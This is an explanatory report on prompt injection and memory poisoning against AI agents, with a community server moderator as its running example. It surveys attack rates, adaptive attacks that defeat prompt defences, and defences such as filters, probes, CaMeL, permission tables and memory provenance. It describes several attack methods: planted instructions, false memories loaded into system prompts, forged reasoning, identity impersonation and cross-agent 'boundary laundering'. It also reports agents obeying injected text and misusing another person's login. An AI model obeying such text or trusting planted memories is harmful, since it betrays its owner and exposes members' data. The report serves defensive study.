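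The results also depend on where researchers look. Unit 42 found 37.8% of its injections in plain view, while Khodayari and colleagues classified 87% of theirs as invisible to human visitors. About half of those invisible injections were in technical headers that browsers never display. None of these surveys covers much of social media or private chat servers, where community-facing agents work.

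### Why confirmed harms are few

In laboratory tests on OpenClaw and Hermes, Dash and colleagues stored false memories in 50.46% of their attempts, and other experiments reached much higher rates. But the two criminal cases with confirmed victims, at Cline and Meta, did not depend on an agent's memory. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers are still the main people using memory poisoning. The companies that Microsoft caught are an exception, but they wanted to be recommended, not to steal money.

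One possible explanation is that few people are trying. Only 13 of the more than 15,000 injections in the web surveys were meant to steal data, which supports this explanation for theft. An agent that read 100 random pages a day from the archive would encounter an injection of any kind about once every three and a half years. Google suggests that criminals consider the attack too much trouble, because even a hijacked agent often could not carry out a harmful task reliably.

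If so, the shortage of attackers could end quickly. At Meta, where the method was easy and the accounts were valuable, thousands of people had theirs stolen. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing prompt injection tools to attack agents. The marketing buttons spread once free software made them easy to add, and theft could spread the same way.

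Poor detection might also hide some of the harm. The web surveys began by searching for set phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, so they would have missed false claims that contained no command. Microsoft also advises security teams to search links for specific words, such as "remember" and "trusted".

The effects of a memory attack may also be hard to see. The abuse of Meta's assistant took months to become public, even though people who lose an Instagram account usually notice and complain. Someone who receives a slightly biased recommendation may never have a reason to complain, and, as Kasabji points out, a poisoned memory may leave no malware or stolen password for an investigator to find. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against large and obvious memory attacks, but only weak evidence against subtle ones.

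Attacks may also be harder in real conditions than in the laboratory. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 ordinary injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed commercial models did so in 0.6% of runs, and small open models in 4.2%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, without the formatting that shows which parts are hidden.

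Some of the low rates partly reflect failed runs rather than resistance to the attack. When the models received the full web response, they obeyed the injected instructions in only 0.2% of runs, but 25.8% of runs ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

The test results also reflect the methods of today's attackers more than the difficulty of real conditions. Nearly all of the injections were blunt orders to drop the current task, which providers train models to resist. Pulipaka and colleagues found that skilled attackers can do much better against the same model by optimising the wording of their attacks. The web tests covered only summarising, so they don't show how often an agent with tools or memory would do something harmful.

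Deployed products have some protections that most experiments lack. An agent with months of true memories is less likely to retrieve a false one, as several laboratory studies found when they added a history. Researchers usually test a fixed version of a product, but companies can change theirs after someone reports an attack, so a published method may no longer work when an attacker tries it.

Torres and colleagues also object to some of the high laboratory rates, calling experiments such as MINJA impractical because the attacker needs direct access to the agent or its memory. This criticism is fair for a private email assistant. But Meta's support assistant and the ElizaOS agent took requests from anyone, and the radio server's moderator would too, so this laboratory condition is realistic for an agent in a public role.

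The lack of reported thefts through web pages is probably due mostly to attackers being few and unskilled, because researchers have searched over a billion addresses and found very few attempts. For memory poisoning, there is too little evidence to tell whether it is rare or poorly detected. Microsoft's published count covers only the links, not the planted memories or their effect on later answers. The companies that run assistants could find out by checking a sample of saved memories for planted entries, with users' consent, and measuring how often later answers relied on them.

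## Defences in the model and in filters

An owner who has to let strangers write to her agent can still try to make attacks less likely to work. Providers train models to resist hostile text. Owners and harness developers can label outside text, add warnings to the prompt, or run a filter that looks for attacks. All of these measures reduce how often attacks work, but how much they help depends heavily on whether the attacker has adapted to the defence and whether the hostile text contains a command.

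### Ranking instructions by source

Providers train models to resolve conflicts between instructions by rank. The provider's rules come first, then the developer's or owner's, then the user's, and text from web pages or tools should have no authority of its own. For example, if a member tells the radio server's moderator to skip the owner's two warnings, the moderator should still give them. To teach this order, a provider generates conversations in which lower-ranked text contradicts higher-ranked text, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked text.

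OpenAI calls this order the instruction hierarchy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.99% success rate for the company's flagship model in tests where a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, so these tests can show little further progress.

Ranking helps less on the radio server, where messages from the owner and the members may all rank as user text. It also doesn't apply to false claims, which contain no instructions.

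Memory can even make the ranking work against the owner. Dash and colleagues point out that Hermes loads a copy of its memory into the system prompt in each session. A member's false claim would enter the context as an ordinary chat message but, once saved to memory, would appear the next day in the system prompt, which the model is trained to give the highest priority. A test of whether the model follows the system prompt over a conflicting user message would not detect this.

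### Training against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, a provider attacks its own model, trains it to resist the attacks that worked, and repeats the process. Writing attacks by hand is slow, so OpenAI built a model, GPT-Red, to write them. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve by competing.

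OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers by recreating a public contest on indirect injection. Both attacked GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. A test that relies on human attackers may therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

Training against GPT-Red seems to work. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the hostile instructions in 3.77% of attempts, and its successor, Astra, did so in 0.21%. As TechRepublic notes, these figures are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. They also come from the same family of attackers that OpenAI used for training, so they mostly show how well the model resists familiar kinds of attack. For its fixed set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker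 that had produced no training data. This is a better check, but OpenAI doesn't describe doing anything similar for the injection tests.

### Labels and warnings in the prompt

The radio server's owner cannot retrain the model, but she can change its prompt. A hardened system prompt contains explicit rules against following instructions in outside content. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell where it begins and ends, usually with a reminder not to follow instructions in that text. OpenClaw's labelled boundaries are a simple form of spotlighting.

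Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences of this sort against documents designed to plant false memories:

- plain hardening, which told the model not to form memories because outside content asked it to;
- optimised hardening, in which GEPA, an automated method for improving prompts, repeatedly revised those rules against attacks that tried to evade them;
- spotlighting, which put every document inside tags for untrusted content and added a strict reminder not to form memories from it;
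- plain hardening and spotlighting together.

They tested each defence against their original attack and then against an adaptive one, made by running the same automated search with access to the format of the defended prompt. The table shows the write rates for behaviour goals in the set-up where the model saves its own memories, with the original attack first in each cell and the adaptive one second. With no defence, the original attack had write rates of 64–99.8%.

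| Model | Plain hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Plain hardening and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8%, 93.2% | 0.0%, 2.6% | 69.6%, 84.0% | 16.0%, 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6%, 90.4% | 1.2%, 15.2% | 4.6%, 4.8% | 1.8%, 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0%, 6.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.2% |
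| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6%, 98.8% | 6.2%, 64.6% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89.4%, 96.6% | 0.4%, 25.2% | 78.8%, 67.4% | 68.2%, 56.4% |

Optimised hardening held the rate for the original attack to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6 and to 1.2% or less on the other five models. The adaptive attack raised it to 64.6% on Kimi and 25.2% on DeepSeek (the paper's text gives 21.8%). An owner who tested only the original attack would have thought her Kimi agent was fairly safe. The pattern was the same for agent-action goals, but at lower rates. On Kimi, for example, the adaptive attack raised the write rate from 2.5% to 37.5%.

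No defence worked best on every model. With spotlighting, the adaptive attack succeeded 3.2% of the time on Kimi but 67.4% of the time on DeepSeek, while optimised hardening worked much better on DeepSeek than on Kimi. Plain hardening stopped every attack on Gemini and hardly any on GPT-5.4. An owner would therefore need to test a defence on her own model and retest it if she changed models. The study did not combine spotlighting with optimised hardening, though each might have covered the other's weaknesses.

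Even the low success rates for adaptive attacks may understate the risk. For several pairs of defence and model, such as spotlighting on DeepSeek, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the original. An attacker could have kept the original, so the search did not find the best attack available. A more persistent attacker might also beat the defences with rates near zero.

Both kinds of hardening let users save memories by asking directly. But an agent working as a moderator also has to remember things it learns from strangers' posts, such as who posted a scam link and when. A strict rule against forming memories from outside content would block these memories, and a looser one would leave the model to judge which memories are legitimate. If a separate memory manager writes the memories, rules in the agent's own prompt may not affect it.

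Dash and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest defence, a precise policy on what the agent may store. On the same model, OpenClaw, which saves memories more conservatively, stored 34.25% of their attacks, while Hermes stored 66.67%. For plausible false facts with no command, OpenClaw stored 8.33% and Hermes 64.50%. The comparison supports their advice but doesn't isolate the policy's effect, because the two harnesses also differ in other ways, such as how soon they compress their memory.

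### Scanners that read the text first

A scanner inspects text before the model sees it, then blocks the text or removes the suspicious part. Dash and colleagues tested whether four scanners built to catch prompt injection could also catch memory poisoning. They also retrained or adapted three of the scanners for this task. PromptArmor, which did best overall, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its guard.

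| Scanner | Attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
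| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

All four scanners missed most of the weak-signal attacks, which look like ordinary facts or records. Retraining did not help much, so Dash and colleagues conclude that the problem is structural. The partial exception was PIGuard, which caught more than twice the share of weak-signal attacks after retraining but still missed over half and raised many more false alarms. More training could not fully solve the problem, because the text alone isn't enough to determine whether a plausible claim is true.

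Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with a scanner that finds the hostile passage in a document and removes it. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the passage. The two studies used different measures, however, and different attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues surrounded each false memory with wording meant to get the model to save it, which gave the scanner something to find, while a weak-signal attack has no such wording.

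### Probes that read activations

Probes can look for signs of an attack in the model's activations instead of the text. Pulipaka and colleagues averaged a model's activations over each document and trained small classifiers to tell poisoned documents from clean ones. The best probe for each of six models had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A probe gives each document a score *s*, and someone has to choose a threshold above which it raises an alarm. A low threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals a simple probability:

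AUROC = P(*s* of a random poisoned document > *s* of a random clean document)

A probe that scores documents at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every poisoned document above every clean one has an AUROC of 1.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can catch far fewer than 95% of attacks. Suppose the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow bell curves of equal width, and the owner accepts false alarms on 1% of clean documents. The probe would then catch about 41% of attacks with an AUROC of 0.93, 50% with 0.95, and 83% with 0.99. Real scores may have a different shape, so the owner has to measure the catch rate directly at the chosen threshold.

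Probes need little training data, and as few as 125 documents were enough for an AUROC above 0.95. But whether a probe made for one model works on another depends on how the two models' activations are matched. With a basic matching method, transferred probes did no better than chance (0.48–0.54). With a method that rotates one model's activations to line up with the other's, they reached 0.74–0.85, close to the 0.77–0.88 of probes trained on the target model in the same test. An owner who rents a commercial model usually cannot read its activations, so she has to rely on the provider to run a probe.

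It's less clear what the probes detect. The attacks share a reusable template, so a probe might partly recognise the template's wording. Pulipaka and colleagues think the probes detect the model processing the instruction to write a memory, because the separation was clearest in the middle and later layers. If so, a probe might miss a false fact that arrives without such an instruction. The adaptive attacks targeted the prompt defences rather than the probes, so these results don't show how well a probe would resist someone trying to evade it.

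### What a filter would do on a busy server

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the radio server grows until it receives 10,000 posts a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious posts with false alarms on 1% of the rest. Each day it would produce:

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 attacks caught;
- 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 attacks missed, or one every two days;
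- 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms.

Only about 9% of the flagged posts would be attacks, because harmless posts are much more common. If the owner reviewed every flag, she would read about 110 posts a day to find nine or ten attacks. If the filter hid flagged posts from the moderator, the moderator would miss about 100 legitimate posts a day. Some of these might be reports from members who quoted a scam to complain about it.

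This imaginary filter is also better than the ones in the studies. At the same false-alarm rate, PromptArmor caught 68% of the attacks in its test, and at that rate it would miss about three attacks a day. If scores followed bell curves, a probe would need an AUROC of about 0.998 to match the imaginary filter. The filter's 95% catch rate is also an average over attacks, and an attacker who can see which posts get a reaction can keep rewording one until it gets through.

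A missed attack does not always succeed, since the model may still ignore it. The chance that both defences fail is

P(both fail) = P(filter misses) × P(model obeys | filter misses)

The second term may be higher than the model's usual failure rate, because text that looks harmless to a filter may also look harmless to the model.

Memory makes each miss more harmful because the effects can outlast the conversation. A post that gets past both defences can leave a false note that affects every later decision to which it seems relevant, and the attacker doesn't have to get past the filter again. At 0.5 missed posts a day, if one in ten left such a note and each note lasted 90 days, the moderator would have an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × 90 = 4.5 false notes at any time. Halving how long the notes last would reduce that number as much as halving the misses, so finding and deleting false notes sooner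 can help as much as a better filter.

### What the newest system cards test

A system card describes a model and the safety tests its developer ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 in every prompt-injection test. However, it adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Without the extra safeguards used in products, Opus 5.5 also refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests. A model can therefore become better at resisting injection while becoming worse at refusing harmful requests.

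Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a set of indirect injections from the security company Gray Swan. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes a 0.2% chance of success in one attempt and 2.0% within 15, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Cheaper models may matter more to an owner whose moderator reads thousands of posts a day. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a large improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5.

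OpenAI also used a Gray Swan attack set to test Astra, and estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts. This figure is not comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because the two tests contained different attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both, and the attack success rate was 20.0% on Anthropic's test and 27.0% on OpenAI's. OpenAI's set comes from contests held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so it measures how well old attacks work on a new model. Attackers with access to Astra could try to adapt their attacks to it.

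Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of that older model, in which a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%. The model probably resisted nearly every attempt in some scenarios and failed quickly in others, so the average is a poor guide to the risk for any particular agent.

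Products add further layers of defence to the model. In a browser test described in The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), attacks on Opus 5 alone succeeded 3.70% of the time. Anthropic then added probes that check what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

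The Gray Swan tests cover coding, tool use and computer use, and an attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action such as stealing or destroying data. They do not measure whether a false note survives into a later session. In an OpenAI test that is closer to a public channel, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board full of posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. This is a large improvement, but the agent did not need to use the board, whereas a moderator has to read its channels and act on what people write there.

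OpenAI also tested "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and launched on 29 September. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks by GPT-Red, and none of the attacks succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red revised an email after seeing how the dot had responded to the previous version, and all 2,638 attempts failed. These are strong results against an adaptive attacker, but each revised email went to a fresh context without the earlier attacks, so the test could not measure the effects of gradual pressure or a poisoned memory. An attack also counted as successful only if it caused an unauthorised action, such as forwarding mail or diverting a payment, so a dot that accepted a false claim and noted it down would have passed.

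Human testers found some weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules on confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says it is still addressing known vulnerabilities, but considers the remaining attacks hard to carry out because they usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

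Persistence caused some problems even without an attacker. When OpenAI gave dots a sequence of related tasks with changing limits, moderate violations of those limits, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten. A moderator agent handles far more than ten tasks between visits from its owner.

These are all the developers' own accounts of their tests, sometimes with help from outside companies. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating it. This is a reason to want independent tests, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

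### Whether the problem can be fully solved

In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued its warning the same month. The best-known reply, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, contrasts OpenAI's admission with later results from Anthropic, in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic has not made so strong a claim about prompt injection as a whole. According to The Space Lab, it has repeatedly said that prompt injection remains an active problem, partly because attackers adapt once they know the defences.

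Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. The security centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, where the remedy works whatever the attacker writes. Tests can't establish that a language model is protected to this standard, because they cover only the attacks that somebody tried. Another standard is a failure rate low enough for a particular job. Progress towards that has been fast since 2025, and defences may already meet it for some jobs.

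One episode supports both positions. GPT-Red discovered a type of direct injection that uses fake reasoning, similar to the forged reasoning in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Training greatly reduced the weakness once OpenAI knew about it. Before that, a model trained to resist injection had almost no protection against an attack its developers had not thought of, and nobody can tell from current scores how many such attacks remain.

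In March 2026 OpenAI compared prompt injection to social engineering, in which someone deceives an employee. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) describes this as a move away from treating prompt injection as an input-filtering problem. The comparison makes a complete solution seem less likely, since no company expects its staff never to be fooled. A sensible company limits what one deceived employee can do, and an owner can limit her agent in the same way by restricting its permissions and checking its memory.

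Human oversight does not easily catch what these defences miss. Anthropic advised users of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection. According to VentureBeat, Simon Willison objected that it was unfair to expect this of people who are not programmers. Keeping watch would be harder still for the owner of the radio server, who set up a moderator so that she would not have to watch the channels herself.

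## Defences in the design of the agent

An owner can assume that somebody will eventually deceive her agent, and limit in advance what a deceived agent can do. Most of the controls for this are in the software around the model. They determine what text reaches the part of the agent that acts, what it may store, and which actions need a person's approval. Some of them provide guarantees that hold whatever an attacker writes, but the controls also hinder useful work and can't verify a stranger's claims.

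### CaMeL: a planner that never reads strangers' text

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. One can use tools but reads only trusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) implements this idea. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of CaMeL and proposes an extension.

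Suppose the radio server's owner asks her agent to announce the address of the new swap-meet hall, which Bob posted in the events channel. The planner, a model that sees only her request and the descriptions of the tools, writes a short program:

```
post = latest_post(channel="events", author=bob_id)
address = reader("Find the address of the hall", post)
publish_notice(address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line it gives Bob's post to the quarantined reader, a model without tools, and stores the reader's answer in the variable `address`. The planner never sees the post or the answer. If the post also contains an order to remove a member, the order has no effect, because the program has no removal step and the reader cannot add one.

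The post can still affect the address. An attacker who took over Bob's account could get the reader to return a link to a scam site, and the program would publish it. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against policies that developers write as code. On the radio server, a policy could block any notice whose text came from a member until the owner approves it.

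The first part of this design guarantees what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it cannot create a new one. The guarantee comes from the system's structure, so it doesn't depend on the planner recognising an attack.

CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), it solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style jobs with planted injections, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

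CaMeL suits a moderator less well than an office assistant because it assumes a trusted user whose request the planner may read, and most of a moderator's turns start with a stranger's message. The owner could instead have the planner work from her standing instructions and write one program for all new posts, which would use the reader to check whether a post is spam and warn its author if so. Members' text would then enter only as data. A member could still mislead the reader into misjudging a post and get somebody an unfair warning, but could not make the program send out the member list. The moderator would also be unable to respond to anything the program did not cover, such as a member's report that a friend's account has been stolen.

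### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so it may detect a forbidden action after much of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a set of states, and a model checker examines every possible path through them for violations. If the checker finds one, the planner receives the path that led to it as feedback and tries again.

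One of their example rules applies directly to moderation:

always (remove_user is called ⇒ the user argument is trusted)

On the radio server, the account number that the chat platform attaches to a post could count as trusted, while a name written in the post would not. The moderator could then remove the author of a spam post, but not a person accused in someone else's post. The same method can require steps to happen in order, such as approval before removal.

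The rule covers the removal's argument, the account number, but not necessarily the reason for the removal. If a member's accusation leads the program to the branch that removes a post's author, the account number still counts as trusted. The owner could make the policy count the accusation as a source too, but then the moderator could not remove anyone based on a member's report. The checker also treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it will reject some safe plans.

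To track trust through a plan, Nikolaou and colleagues rank sources from most to least trusted, and give any value derived from several sources the rank of the least trusted one:

distrust(z) = max(distrust(x), distrust(y)), where z comes from x and y

A summary of nine messages from the owner and one from a stranger would therefore be treated as text from a stranger. This rule is strict, but a looser rule would let an attacker hide a claim among reliable ones.

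### Where the guarantee stops

A system of several agents can be unsafe even if each agent runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three such agents, all using GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one searched a database and one sent messages. The researchers asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider as well.

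The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats requests as trusted text. That planner followed the planted instruction in the summary and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They find that, under mild assumptions, any system of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

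The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels for talking to each other, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted values that the receiving planner cannot read. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is small but matters because the demonstration shows that an attacker who targets the boundary between agents can get through it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

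Memory creates a similar boundary between sessions. CaMeL treats the system prompt as trusted, and some harnesses load memory into it. If the reader extracts a claim from a member's post on Monday and the harness saves it as plain text, the planner may treat that claim as trusted on Tuesday. To keep the guarantee, the harness would have to save the tags with the claim and keep untrusted entries away from the planner in every later session.

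### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a simpler test of whether an agent should act without supervision. It considers three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these. If a job needs all three, the agent's actions should go through human approval or another reliable check.

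The radio moderator has all three, since it reads strangers' posts, has the member records and can remove people. The owner could divide the job between two agents, one that reads the channels and drafts proposals but cannot carry them out, and another that carries out her orders but does not read the channels. The drawback is that neither agent could deal with spam while she is asleep.

The rule limits how much damage an injection can do, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads posts and publishes notices but has no private data could send a scam link to several thousand people.

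The rule also depends on what counts as a session. A new session normally clears untrusted text, so an agent could read the web in one session and handle private data in the next. Persistent memory can bring that text back. An agent that loads yesterday's log at the start of a session is still processing strangers' words, even if nobody has posted yet. To apply the rule to an agent with memory, its owner would have to count the sources of the memory as well as the current inputs.

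### Who may give orders

Several failures in the live exercises came from agents that inferred authority from a name, a document or a story. A harness can determine authority instead of the model, by keeping a table of permissions indexed by the platform's fixed account identifiers and checking the sender's entry before it allows a turn to use a tool. An attacker who changed their display name to the owner's would then gain no permissions, even in a new private channel.

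A conversation should not be able to change the table either. If a member says that the owner has put him in charge of the sales channel, the harness can ask her to confirm, and his permissions stay the same until she answers. A warning in the prompt is a weak substitute. In experiments by So and colleagues with misplaced logins, an unverified claim of permission was enough to get two models to enter another person's account in most runs.

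The files that hold the owner's rules need the same protection. The harness can make them read-only for the agent, and the agent can propose changes for the owner to approve. The owner should approve a fixed copy of a document, not a link whose contents outsiders can edit. File permissions help only if the agent cannot override them, so the agent must not have an unrestricted command shell.

These measures make legitimate delegation slower. A volunteer who has taken over the sales channel has to wait until the owner updates the table. The owner also needs a way to regain access if somebody steals her account, since the harness would accept the thief's instructions as hers. A second account or a recovery code set up in advance would work, as long as the agent doesn't decide whether to accept it.

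In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agent standards. The concept paper proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments on how organisations could use existing identity standards to identify an agent, limit what it may do on someone's behalf and record its actions. It set no requirements. Such standards could establish which agent acted and under whose authority, but the radio moderator could not use them to judge whether a member's accusation is honest.

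### Keeping track of where a memory came from

The harness can identify which account sent a message or which page a tool opened. If it saves that information with each memory, a later session can treat a member's claim as a claim rather than as a fact. A summary of poisoned content looks just like a summary of honest content, so the system described in *MemLineage* (2026) attaches a cryptographically signed trust label to each memory and records which earlier memories it came from.

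The label's position in the text can matter a great deal. When So and colleagues moved the account holder's name from the end of a stored login to a field at the start of the line, misuse fell from 23 runs in 35 to four for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and from 28 to three for Claude Sonnet 5. The two formats also differed in syntax, so position may not be the only cause. In follow-up tests that named the account holder within the sentence, the agents misused none of the logins in 720 runs. That total excludes the test with a false claim of permission.

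When the field at the start named the wrong person, misuse rose to 32 and 30 runs, so the harness rather than the model must fill in the source, using the authenticated account. For the moderator, "account 5512 said that this shop is reliable" is a safer entry than "this shop is reliable", but only if the software supplied the account number.

Separate stores give stronger protection than labels. When So and colleagues tested 54 ways of writing and searching a shared memory, the agent retrieved somebody else's login for between 28.9% and 99.6% of the required apps, depending on the method. Only dividing the store by user eliminated the problem. On the radio server, the agent could keep what each member says in private in a separate store and open it only when talking to that member. A member who filled his store with lies would then not affect anyone else.

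The moderator still needs some shared memory to keep track of warnings. A natural time to check an entry is when it moves from a private store to the shared one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, MAPLE-Guard, that inspects entries at this point. The survey also describes PerMIT, in which a person confirms an exact value for use with a particular tool. For example, the radio server's owner might confirm one web address for use in notices. That confirmation would not cover a similar address, or using the same address to send out member data.

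### AM-Sentry: screening what the agent saves and recalls

Torres and colleagues designed AM-Sentry to stop the email attacks they had developed against agents' memory. One part decides what an agent may save, and an optional second part screens what the agent retrieves. They tested three policies for saving, each stricter than the last.

The loosest check uses a language model to judge whether a note is likely to be useful later. It blocked almost nothing on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is unsurprising because the attacker writes the note to look useful.

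The middle policy has the model score each note from 0 to 1 on four scales: future usefulness *u*, reliability *r*, type *t* and how identifiable its origin is, *o*. Facts get a type score of 0, preferences 0.5 and instructions 1. The user's own statements score 1 for origin and messages from untrusted senders score 0.2. Ordinary code then computes

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

and admits the note if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted sender has V = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. This is a numerical version of a rule that many owners might write, to store facts from strangers but not orders.

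Under the strictest policy, a model scores each note on seven items. The policy rejects a note outright if one score indicates that the note could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. Otherwise, it combines the other six scores, which cover such things as the source and whether anyone can verify the claim. A second model checks for signs that the note manipulated the first.

Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the false memories. Under the strictest policy, they stored 15% on average with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, which could not apply the checklist reliably. The retrieval screen discards a memory if it is irrelevant to the request, contains directions, contradicts trusted information, or makes an unverifiable claim from an untrusted source. Adding this screen reduced the rate of fully successful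 attacks to below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama.

The agents lost little ability to do their jobs. In the memory system that Torres and colleagues analysed most closely, the score for how well the agent's answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, in most of the affected set-ups. ExpeL's performance fell further as the policy became stricter.

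These results come from tests against attackers who did not know about the defence. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and did not test adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew the formulas could word an instruction as a fact. An attacker could also try to influence the scores through any of their text that the scoring model reads.

### A-MemGuard: comparing memories with one another

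A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025, is based on the idea that one false memory should conflict with several true ones. As *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes it, the system works out the line of reasoning each retrieved memory would lead to and measures how far that reasoning differs from the rest. It discards the outliers and stores a lesson about each so that the agent can avoid repeating the mistake.

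Suppose a wave of spam arrives and the moderator recalls records of five earlier waves. Four support hiding the posts and warning the accounts. The fifth, which an attacker invented, supports removing everyone who joined that week. A-MemGuard would discard the fifth record. A scanner that looks for commands might accept it, because it contains none.

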